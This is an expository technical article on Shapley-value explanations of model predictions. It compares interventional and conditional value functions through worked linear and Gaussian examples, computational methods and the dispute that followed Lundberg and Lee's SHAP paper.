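# True to the model or true to the data: choosing the value function for Shapley explanations of predictions

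## What a Shapley attribution is and the choice it leaves open

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the members of a group who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of players who gain by joining forces. Since around 2010, machine learning researchers have also used it to divide a single model prediction among the model's input features (a person's age, income or blood pressure, say), which they treat as the players. Each feature gets a number for how far it pushed the output up or down, and the set of these numbers is called a feature attribution.

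Nobody disputes the Shapley formula for dividing a prediction among the features, but it requires the model's output when some features are unknown. An ordinary model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to choose how to fill in the missing ones. When features are correlated, two reasonable choices can give very different explanations of the same prediction.

### Dividing a prediction

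Let $f$ be the model, a function that takes $M$ features and returns a number such as a price, a risk score or a probability. The explained input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_M)$ is the case whose prediction we want to account for. To divide that prediction among the features, we need something to compare it with, usually the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ is a case drawn at random from the data. The task is to find numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$, one for each feature, that add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.

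In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) give an example that uses a Naive Bayes classifier to predict whether Titanic passengers survived. With no information about a passenger, the model gives a 32% chance of survival. For one adult woman travelling third class, it predicts 67%. Only being female raises her prediction; travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko could calculate these contributions directly from the model's equation because Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class. Most models have no equation that separates into one term per feature, so they set out to develop a method that would work on any classifier.

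The Shapley value takes into account how the prediction changes when several features are hidden together, because hiding one feature at a time can miss their effect. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so hiding one at a time suggests that neither matters. With both hidden, however, the chance of a 1 is only 3/4, so the two values together must account for the remaining quarter.

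### The formula

In game theory a group of players $N = \{1, \dots, M\}$ comes with a function $v$ that gives the worth $v(S)$ of every subset $S$ of players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. For the purpose of explaining a prediction, the players are features, a subset $S$ is a coalition (the features treated as known at one step of the calculation), and $v$ is the value function, the rule for what the model outputs when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

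$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$, the amount the output changes when feature $i$ becomes known in addition to the features in $S$. If the features become known one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. This happens in $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ of the $M!$ possible orders. So $\phi_i$ is the average marginal contribution of feature $i$ over all orders.

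With two features there are two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

Adding the two lines cancels the middle terms and leaves $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)$. For "1 OR 1", if a hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, $v(\emptyset) = 3/4$ and $v$ is 1 for the other three sets. Each input gets $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac18$, and the two attributions sum to $\tfrac14$, which is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)$.

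An exact calculation with $M$ features needs $2^M$ values of $v$, so three features need eight. This becomes impractical beyond roughly ten features, according to *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). Software then has to sample coalitions or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. This computational problem is separate from the question of what $v$ should be, although the same software tends to handle both.

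People choose this formula over other averages because of a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- Dummy: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
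- Linearity: the shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the shares by it.

All four are statements about $v$, not the model $f$, though each is easy to confuse with a similar statement about $f$. Symmetry is an example. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. The model is symmetric in its two inputs, but at the input $(2,2)$ the first feature gets $1-p$ and the second $1-q$, which differ unless $p = q$. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a breach of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the result makes sense, because the value further from its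 own average moves the sum further from its average. The theorem holds on either view. When $p \neq q$, $v$ is not symmetric, since knowing the rarer value changes the expected output more than knowing the common one.

Sundararajan and Najmi also apply the dummy property to the model, requiring that a feature the model never uses receive zero attribution. The capital letter in "Dummy property" marks this stronger requirement. Whether an attribution meets it depends on how one builds $v$ from $f$.

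### Two ways for a feature to be unknown

A machine learning model is not a coalitional game by default, so its user has to construct one, as Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey. Štrumbelj and Kononenko at first did this by retraining the classifier on every subset of features, so that the model for $S$ was trained without the others. In 2010 they dropped the retraining and averaged the model's output over all possible values of the unknown features, each equally likely. Another option is to take the missing values from one fixed reference case, the baseline. The two constructions that now dominate both average over the data.

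The interventional value function is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, $x_S$ holds the known values from the explained input, and $X_{\bar S}$ is a random draw of the absent features from their own joint distribution, regardless of $x_S$. This is easy to calculate. We take a set of reference cases (the background data), overwrite the columns in $S$ with the values of the explained input, run the model on every row and average the outputs. The absent features stay correlated with one another because they come from the same row, but they no longer depend on the known features.

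The conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The conditional version draws the absent features from their distribution among cases that share the known values. Chen and colleagues illustrate this in the survey with a person whose weight is known but whose body mass index (BMI) is not. The conditional version averages only over BMIs that make sense for someone of that weight, while the interventional version averages over everybody's BMI and so pairs heavy people with the BMIs of very light ones. A combination that the data would hardly ever produce is called an off-manifold input (the manifold is the region of feature values where real cases lie). The conditional version avoids such inputs, but its distribution can be hard to estimate. If the known value is a height of 5.879 feet, almost nobody in the data will be exactly that height,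 so one has to model the conditional distribution instead of computing it directly from matching rows.

Both versions go by several names. The interventional version is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and Sundararajan and Najmi call it Random Baseline Shapley. The conditional version is also called "observational", "on-manifold", or Conditional Expectations Shapley (CES). "Marginal" is the most confusing of these labels because it has two meanings. A "marginal contribution" is the change that one more feature makes, and both versions average marginal contributions. In "marginal Shapley values", the word refers to the marginal distribution of the absent features, which does not depend on the known features. Only the interventional version uses that distribution.

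"Interventional" can also mislead. The term comes from the theory of causation, where $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets a variable by hand instead of observing it, and some papers write the function as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. Here the intervention changes only the numbers fed to the model, not anyone's actual weight. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" in the survey for this reason.

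For some data the choice makes no difference. If the features are mutually independent, then knowing $x_S$ says nothing about the others, so that

$$p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\bar S})$$

for every coalition, and the two averages run over the same distribution. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, check this on the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with features that average zero. At the input $(1,1,1)$ with independent features, both versions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3.

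Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and claim that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. This is too strong for a given model. If $f$ returns a constant, both versions give zeros on any data. If $f$ uses only $x_1$, and $x_1$ is independent of two other features that are correlated with each other, the versions also agree. They can differ only if a feature the model uses is statistically dependent on other features.

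Even when features are dependent, both value functions also give the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ when no feature is known and $f(x)$ when all are known. By efficiency, the attributions therefore sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ in both versions. Many users check that an explanation's attributions have the right sum, but they can't use this check to find out which version they have.

### A feature and its exact copy

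Janzing and colleagues give about the smallest example in which the two versions part. The model has two inputs and ignores the second:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1.$$

In the data, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, so $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ never occur. Both features are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, and the average prediction is 1/2. For the input $(1,1)$ the prediction is 1, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 1/2 between the two features.

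| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs, where $x_2 = 1$ is known and $x_1$ is not. The interventional version draws $x_1$ from its own distribution, which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the value is 1/2. Half of those draws give the model the input $(0,1)$, which never occurs in the data. In the conditional version, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the value is 1.

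Putting the columns into the two-feature formula gives, for the interventional version,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0,$$

and for the conditional version

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

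At the other possible input, $(0,0)$, the same sums come out with minus signs.

Both columns satisfy the four classical properties, and those properties determine both answers. In the conditional game the two features are interchangeable, because either alone is enough to know the output, so symmetry requires an equal split. In the interventional game $x_2$ changes nothing in any coalition, so the dummy property requires an attribution of zero. The axioms therefore cannot settle which answer is right, and one has to argue about $v$. Janzing and colleagues object to the conditional version because it gives 1/4 to an input the model never uses. In its favor, the conditional attribution reflects the fact that somebody who knew only $x_2$ could predict the model's output without error. A feature like $x_2$, which carries information about another feature because the two are correlated, is called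 a proxy.

The conditional attribution to $x_2$ can be nonzero even when the features are not exact copies. If the two binary features have correlation $\rho$ instead of 1, then at $(1,1)$ the conditional value for $x_2$ alone is $(1+\rho)/2$, and its attribution is $\rho/4$. This attribution approaches zero as the features become independent, while the interventional attribution is zero for every $\rho$.

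### One prediction, or a whole data set

The explanations discussed so far each concern one row of data, and the literature calls them local. Global importance describes which features matter to the model across all cases. The two are easy to confuse because the same formula can be used for both. Sundararajan and Najmi note that some older uses of Shapley values in statistics divided up the goodness of fit of a whole regression, and they set this work aside as a different problem.

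One way to get a global explanation from local ones is to compute the attributions for every case and average their absolute values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) mentions this mean absolute value as an important example of such a summary. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling. In the copied-feature example, the conditional attribution of $x_2$ is 1/4 for half of the cases and −1/4 for the rest, so the plain average is zero and the mean absolute value is 1/4.

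The other route uses a different game. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defines the worth of a coalition $S$ as minus the mean squared error of guessing the model's output from the features in $S$ alone. The total to divide is then the variance of the predictions, and the game does not depend on any single input. A global ranking still requires a choice about how to treat the features outside $S$, because the guess from $S$ is itself a value function of the kind defined above.

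### How the dispute began

Much of the confusion goes back to an influential paper by Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and a software package of the same name. They showed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature. They then proved that only one method of this kind, the Shapley value, satisfies three requirements. The constant and the attributions must add up to the prediction. A feature that is missing from the input must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

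The theorem holds for a given way of translating "feature absent" into an input for the model, and so it leaves that translation open. Lundberg and Lee filled the gap with a conditional expectation. Since most models cannot cope with missing inputs, they wrote, one should replace the output for a partly known input by $\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S]$, the expected output given the known features. This is the conditional value function. A few lines further on they simplified it for the sake of computation:

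$$\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S] = \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S} \mid z_S}[f(z)] \approx \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)] \approx f\bigl(z_S, \mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}]\bigr).$$

They labeled the first approximation "assume feature independence" and the second "assume model linearity", and described both assumptions as optional. The expression after the first approximation sign is the interventional value function. Kernel SHAP, their algorithm for arbitrary models, estimates this function without assuming linearity. It takes rows from the training data, overwrites the known features with their values from the input being explained, and averages the model's predictions. Kernel SHAP therefore computes a different quantity from the one the paper defined, and the two can differ greatly on correlated data.

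Readers drew opposite conclusions. Aas and colleagues accepted the definition and treated the conditional Shapley values as the true ones. They considered independence a bad approximation that can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model, so they extended Kernel SHAP to sample the absent features given the known ones. Janzing and colleagues thought the definition was wrong and defended the program's use of independence. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, and cited as examples the work of Aas and colleagues and a 2018 algorithm for tree models that Lundberg had co-written. Sundararajan and Najmi argued that because the many ways to build $v$ all give different results, the uniqueness theorem is "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one explanation.

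In 2020 Lundberg and Lee themselves joined Chen and colleagues in arguing that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. Papers still cite Lundberg and Lee for different versions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional value function as the most common one and cites them for it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the conditional expectation as their convention and describes it as standard. The 2017 paper contains a passage to support each reading. The most widely used packages compute the marginal, or interventional, version, as *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* points out. If a study reports that it "used SHAP values (Lundberg and Lee, 2017)", the numbers are therefore probably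 interventional, but the citation alone does not establish this.

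## Working out both versions for a linear model with correlated features

In a linear model one can work out both sets of Shapley values by hand and see where they part. The model is

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_M x_M,$$

where the coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the output when $x_j$ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay put. Write $\mu_j$ for the average of feature $j$ in the data.

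### The interventional version

The interventional version replaces each absent feature by a random draw from the data, whatever the known features are. In a linear model the average output over these draws equals the output at the average values, so

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \mu_j.$$

When feature $i$ becomes known, a single term changes, from $\beta_i\mu_i$ to $\beta_i x_i$. The marginal contribution is therefore $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ for every coalition $S$, and the average over all orders is the same number:

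$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i).$$

Suppose a risk model adds 2 points per year of age and the average age is 50. A 60-year-old gets 20 points for age, regardless of her other features and how strongly they correlate with age. A feature with a coefficient of zero gets 0 points, as the Dummy property requires.

Aas and colleagues proved this formula for the conditional version with independent features. Chen and colleagues (2020) note that the interventional version gives the same formula on any data. The derivation uses only the averages, so the features need not be normally distributed either. The documentation for the SHAP package's linear explainer gives the formula in nearly the same form, as the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its column mean. The formula fails when the model contains interactions, because one feature's contribution then depends on the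 values of others.

### The conditional version with two features

For the conditional version we need to know what the known features imply about the absent ones. Take two features that follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, variance 1) and have correlation $\rho$. We can write the second as $X_2 = \rho X_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise is independent of $X_1$ and averages zero. If $X_1 = x_1$ is known, the expected value of $X_2$ is therefore $\rho x_1$, and in the same way $x_2$ implies an expected $X_1$ of $\rho x_2$. With $\beta_0 = 0$, the four values of the game are

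$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad v(\{1\}) = \beta_1 x_1 + \rho\beta_2 x_1,$$

$$v(\{2\}) = \beta_2 x_2 + \rho\beta_1 x_2, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2.$$

The two-feature Shapley formula averages the contribution of feature 1 when it comes first with its contribution when it comes second:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[\beta_1 x_1 + \rho\beta_2 x_1\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\beta_1 x_1 - \rho\beta_1 x_2\bigr] = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2).$$

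For feature 2, the same correction appears with the opposite sign:

$$\phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 - \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2).$$

Each attribution starts with the interventional value, $\beta_1 x_1$ or $\beta_2 x_2$. The correlation then moves $\frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$ from feature 2 to feature 1, which leaves the sum unchanged. The term $\frac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$ comes from the order in which feature 1 is added first. Knowing $x_1$ then also changes the expected value of $x_2$, and feature 1 gets the credit for that. The term $-\frac{\rho}{2}\beta_1 x_2$ comes from the other order, in which we already know $x_2$, so feature 1 gets credit only for the difference between $x_1$ and its expected value given $x_2$.

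The same formulas apply to features with other means and standard deviations if each value is measured in standard deviations from its mean and each coefficient is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation. The two versions give the same attributions when $\beta_2 x_1 = \beta_1 x_2$. For example, for a model with coefficients $(1,2)$, both give 1 and 4 at the input $(1,2)$, even if the correlation is 0.99. Agreement on one input is therefore weak evidence that the two versions agree on the model's other inputs.

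### Credit for an unused feature, and changes of sign

Let the coefficients be $(1, 0)$ and let $\rho = 0.8$. Then $f = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$. The table gives the conditional values for two inputs.

| Known features | $v(S)$ at $(1,1)$ | $v(S)$ at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

At $(1,1)$, the conditional version attributes 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.4 to $x_2$. At $(1,-1)$, it attributes 1.4 to $x_1$ and −0.4 to $x_2$. The interventional version attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ at both points.

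The unused feature $x_2$ gets credit because it is informative when it comes first. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ expects an output of 0.8 instead of 0. When $x_2$ comes second, it adds nothing because $x_1$ already determines the output. Its credit is the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4. In general, an unused feature gets $\frac{\rho}{2}\beta_1 x_2$. This agrees with the example of the copied binary feature that Janzing and colleagues use against the conditional version, where the value 1 lies half a unit above its average and the credit with correlation $\rho$ was $\rho/4$.

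At $(1,-1)$, the expected output given $x_2 = -1$ alone is −0.8, so adding $x_1$ raises it by 1.8 to reach the prediction of 1. Feature 1 gets the average of 1 and 1.8, which is 1.4 and exceeds the entire prediction, and the unused feature gets −0.4 to balance it. Inputs like this are rare. When $x_1 = 1$, the second feature has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −1 is three standard deviations below that mean, and only about one case in 740 falls that low.

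The two versions can also give credits of opposite sign when the input is not rare. With the same model, take $(0.2, 1)$, where $x_1$ is only one standard deviation below its expected value of 0.8 given $x_2$. The interventional version gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.2, since its value is above average and its coefficient is positive. The conditional version gives it −0.2, because $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.2 when it comes first but lowers it by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2, when it comes second, and the credit is the average of these two changes.

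Coefficients of opposite sign produce the same effect. With coefficients $(1, -3)$ and input $(1,1)$, the interventional attributions are 1 and −3, while the conditional ones are −0.6 and −1.4. A high $x_1$ suggests a high $x_2$, which lowers the output by more than $x_1$ raises it. The negative conditional attribution for $x_1$ correctly reflects what we learn from $x_1$, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens to the output if they raise $x_1$ and leave $x_2$ alone, because the output goes up.

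### Any number of Gaussian features

With more than two features, several known values can bear on one absent feature, and they may carry overlapping information. Suppose the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with averages $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the table of variances and covariances of all pairs. Then the expected values of the absent features are

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

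The block $\Sigma_{SS}$ holds the covariances among the known features, and $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ holds those between the absent and known features. The formula starts from the average of each absent feature and adjusts it according to how far the known features are from their own averages. Multiplying by the inverse $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ avoids double-counting information that the known features share. For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the formula reduces to $\rho x_1$ when only $x_1$ is known.

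A linear model needs nothing more, because its expected output is its output at these expected values. For a non-linear model, one has to draw samples from the full conditional distribution. To do this, Aas and colleagues also compute that distribution's covariance matrix, by taking the covariances of the absent features and subtracting the part that the known features account for. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* that the formula for the expected values holds for every elliptically symmetric distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian and the heavier-tailed multivariate t-distribution.

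In practice one has to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from data. Aas and colleagues tested how much accuracy this loses on a linear model of three Gaussian features with equal coefficients and the same correlation between every pair. They estimated the conditional distribution from 2,000 training cases and compared the resulting attributions with the exact conditional ones. Kernel SHAP, which treats the features as independent, did well at a correlation of zero. Above a correlation of 0.05, every method that modeled the dependence came closer to the exact values than Kernel SHAP did. Because the comparison was with the conditional version, the experiment shows how soon the two versions diverge as correlation grows, but not which one is preferable.

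### Three features with coefficients 1, 2 and 3

Chen and colleagues studied how correlation affects the split of credit, using the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with standard normal features. At the input $(1,1,1)$, both versions give 1, 2 and 3 when the features are independent. The interventional attributions keep these values for any correlation, because the coefficients, the input and the averages do not change.

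In their next setting only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated. Feature 1 says nothing about the others, so it keeps its credit of 1, and the two-feature formula applies to the remaining pair:

$$\phi_2 = 2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(3 - 2) = 2 + \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

The conditional version gives the two features credits of 2.25 and 2.75 at $\rho = 0.5$, and 2.45 and 2.55 at $\rho = 0.9$. Both credits approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1, because in that limit the features carry the same information, even though one coefficient is 1.5 times the other.

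In the last setting every pair has the correlation $\rho$. If one feature is known to be 1, each of the others has an expected value of $\rho$. If two are known to be 1, the expected value of the third is $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.5$ that is 2/3, less than the sum of two separate contributions of 0.5, because the two known features partly repeat each other. The full game for $\rho = 0.5$ is then:

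| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 3.5 |
| $x_2$ | 4 |
| $x_3$ | 4.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 5.33 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 5.67 |
| all three | 6 |

Averaging over the six orders gives credits of 1.58, 2 and 2.42. Each credit is 58% of the way from the feature's own coefficient to the average coefficient of 2. For a general $\rho$ the fraction is $\rho(3+\rho)/(2(1+\rho))$. When $\rho = 1$ the fraction is 1, so all three features get 2.

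Chen and colleagues say that correlation splits the coefficients as credit between the correlated variables. This description fits positive correlations at an input where every feature is equally far above its average. With a correlation of −0.5 between $x_2$ and $x_3$, the credits at the same input are 1.75 and 3.25, which are further apart than the coefficients. For the model that ignored $x_2$, the credits of 1.4 and −0.4 at $(1,-1)$ are also hard to describe as a split.

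### Computing the matrices once

The Gaussian formula requires a matrix inversion for each coalition, and a separate run through all coalitions for each explained input would be wasteful. Chen and colleagues noticed that the input enters the calculation in a very simple way. Let $Q_S$ be the matrix that keeps the entries of a vector that belong to $S$ and sets the others to zero, and let $U_S$ be the matrix that applies $\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ to the known entries and puts the results in the places of the absent ones. Then the expected value of the whole feature vector is

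$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X_S = x_S] = (Q_{\bar S} - U_S)\,\mu + (Q_S + U_S)\,x.$$

Neither matrix in brackets depends on $x$. Averaging their changes over all orders in which feature $i$ can become known gives two matrices, $T_i^{(\mu)}$ and $T_i^{(x)}$, and with the coefficients written as a row vector $\beta$ the attribution is

$$\phi_i = \beta\, T_i^{(\mu)} \mu + \beta\, T_i^{(x)} x.$$

One matrix per feature is in fact enough. Since $Q_{\bar S}$ is the identity matrix minus $Q_S$, any change in $Q_{\bar S} - U_S$ is exactly the opposite of the change in $Q_S + U_S$. So $T_i^{(\mu)} = -T_i^{(x)}$, and with $T_i$ short for $T_i^{(x)}$ the formula becomes

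$$\phi_i = \beta\, T_i\, (x - \mu).$$

Goldwasser and Hooker use this shorter form, and Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove it for models with several outputs. For two standard normal features and $i = 1$ the matrix is

$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\rho/2 \\ \rho/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying out $\beta\,T_1\,x$ gives the formula for $\phi_1$ found earlier. The 1 in the corner produces the interventional credit $\beta_1 x_1$. The entry $\rho/2$ carries what $x_1$ implies about $x_2$, and $-\rho/2$ takes away what $x_2$ had already implied about $x_1$. Biccari and colleagues read the matrix for any number of features in the same way, with the feature's own diagonal entry as its direct effect and the off-diagonal entries as influences through correlation. They also draw the consequence that a feature's credit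 depends on the values of all the features. Two people of the same age can thus get different credits for age from a purely linear model.

Even with the factoring, the work grows exponentially with the number of features. Inverting a matrix for $M$ features takes on the order of $M^3$ operations, and there are $2^M$ coalitions, so computing the matrices for all features takes on the order of $M^3 2^M$ operations. Going from 10 to 20 features multiplies this by about 8,000. But these matrices only have to be computed once, and each further explanation needs only a few matrix multiplications and an addition.

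Better bookkeeping has since made the exhaustive calculation faster, although the number of subsets still doubles with each added feature. Aanes (2025), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, regresses the model's predictions on every subset of the features and solves all the regressions together as one large system of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. For a linear model, regressions on the training data give the same conditional values as the Gaussian formula with the covariances of those data. With 21 simulated Gaussian features, his three variants of the method solved the 2,097,152 regressions in between 1.4 and 2.5 minutes on a machine with 64 GB of memory. Above about 21 features, the machine ran out of memory.

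Using all coalitions is not always necessary. On the same simulated data, shapr, the software that grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, sampled 200 coalitions in about 6.5 seconds, and its median deviation from the exact answer was below 0.0001. Sampling did worse on a data set of life expectancy by country with 16 features, where shapr took 16 minutes to sample 2,744 of the 65,536 coalitions and had a median deviation of 0.038 years. The exact method took 1.1 minutes for the same data.

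For larger models, Chen and colleagues estimate the matrices from a random sample of orders. Their code is available in the SHAP package as the option "correlation_dependent". This option assumes a multivariate Gaussian distribution, as explained in SHAP's notebook *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation*. The package takes 1,000 samples by default. With that many samples and 1,000 features (measurements of gene activity), the estimate took six hours on a 2018 MacBook Pro.

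### Why correlation slows convergence

Sampling brings in an error that the interventional formula for a linear model never has. Goldwasser and Hooker give the variance of a Shapley value estimated from $m$ random orders as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{1}{m}\operatorname{Var}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the set of features that happen to come before $i$. With independent features the marginal contribution is the same in every order, so the variance is zero and a single order gives the exact answer. Correlation makes the contribution depend on the order. The estimates of Chen and colleagues behave accordingly. They repeated each estimate 20 times with a fixed number of samples and found no spread at all for independent features. The spread grew as the correlation rose.

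In the setting where only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, we can calculate the sampling error directly. Feature 2 contributes $2 + 3\rho$ if it comes before feature 3 and $2 - 2\rho$ if it comes after. These differ by $5\rho$, so the standard error after $m$ random orders is $2.5\rho/\sqrt{m}$. Stronger correlation makes the error larger for a given $m$, though it still falls at the usual $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate.

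Strong correlation also brings the true credits closer together, which makes their order harder to find. At $\rho = 0.9$ they are 2.45 and 2.55, a difference of 0.1. In half of the orders, feature 2 contributes 4.7 and feature 3 contributes 0.3. In the other half, they contribute 0.2 and 4.8. After 1,000 random orders, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.14, and about one run in four would rank the features in the wrong order. Pairing each order with its reverse avoids the error in this small example, because $x_2$ then precedes $x_3$ exactly half of the time. With many correlated features, pairing usually reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

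Goldwasser and Hooker use the linear formula to reduce sampling error in Shapley estimates for non-linear models. They approximate the model near the explained input by a linear one, whose conditional Shapley values they can calculate from matrices like those of Chen and colleagues. Then they estimate the Shapley values of both models from the same sampled coalitions. The difference between the estimated and calculated values for the linear model is its sampling error, and they correct the original model's estimate in proportion to it. In some cases this reduced the variance by as much as 90%. The correction works better when the errors of the two estimates are more closely correlated, and it helps less when the original model is far from linear around the input.

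### A mortality model without body mass index

Chen and colleagues also compared the two versions on data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large American survey. Their sample contained 25,535 people surveyed between 1999 and 2014. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out BMI. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.772, so it gave a randomly chosen person who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 77% of the time.

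The interventional attributions followed the coefficients, and BMI got exactly zero. For the conditional version, Chen and colleagues treated the features as Gaussian, with means and covariances taken from the sample. This is at best an approximation for a feature like age. When they explained the predictions in terms of the four features the model uses, the conditional attributions were similar to the interventional ones, with small shifts from the correlations. When they added BMI to the features being explained, it received credit and the importance of the others fell relative to it.

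The model and its predictions were the same both times. By efficiency, each person's attributions also had the same sum, so any credit BMI received reduced the total for the other four by the same amount. The conditional explanation therefore depends on which columns the analyst lists, including columns the model has no access to. In the extreme case, the list contains a used feature and $k$ exact copies of it that the model ignores. Each of these columns gets a share of $1/(k+1)$, so adding copies can make the used feature's credit arbitrarily small. The interventional version gives each unused column zero, however many there are.

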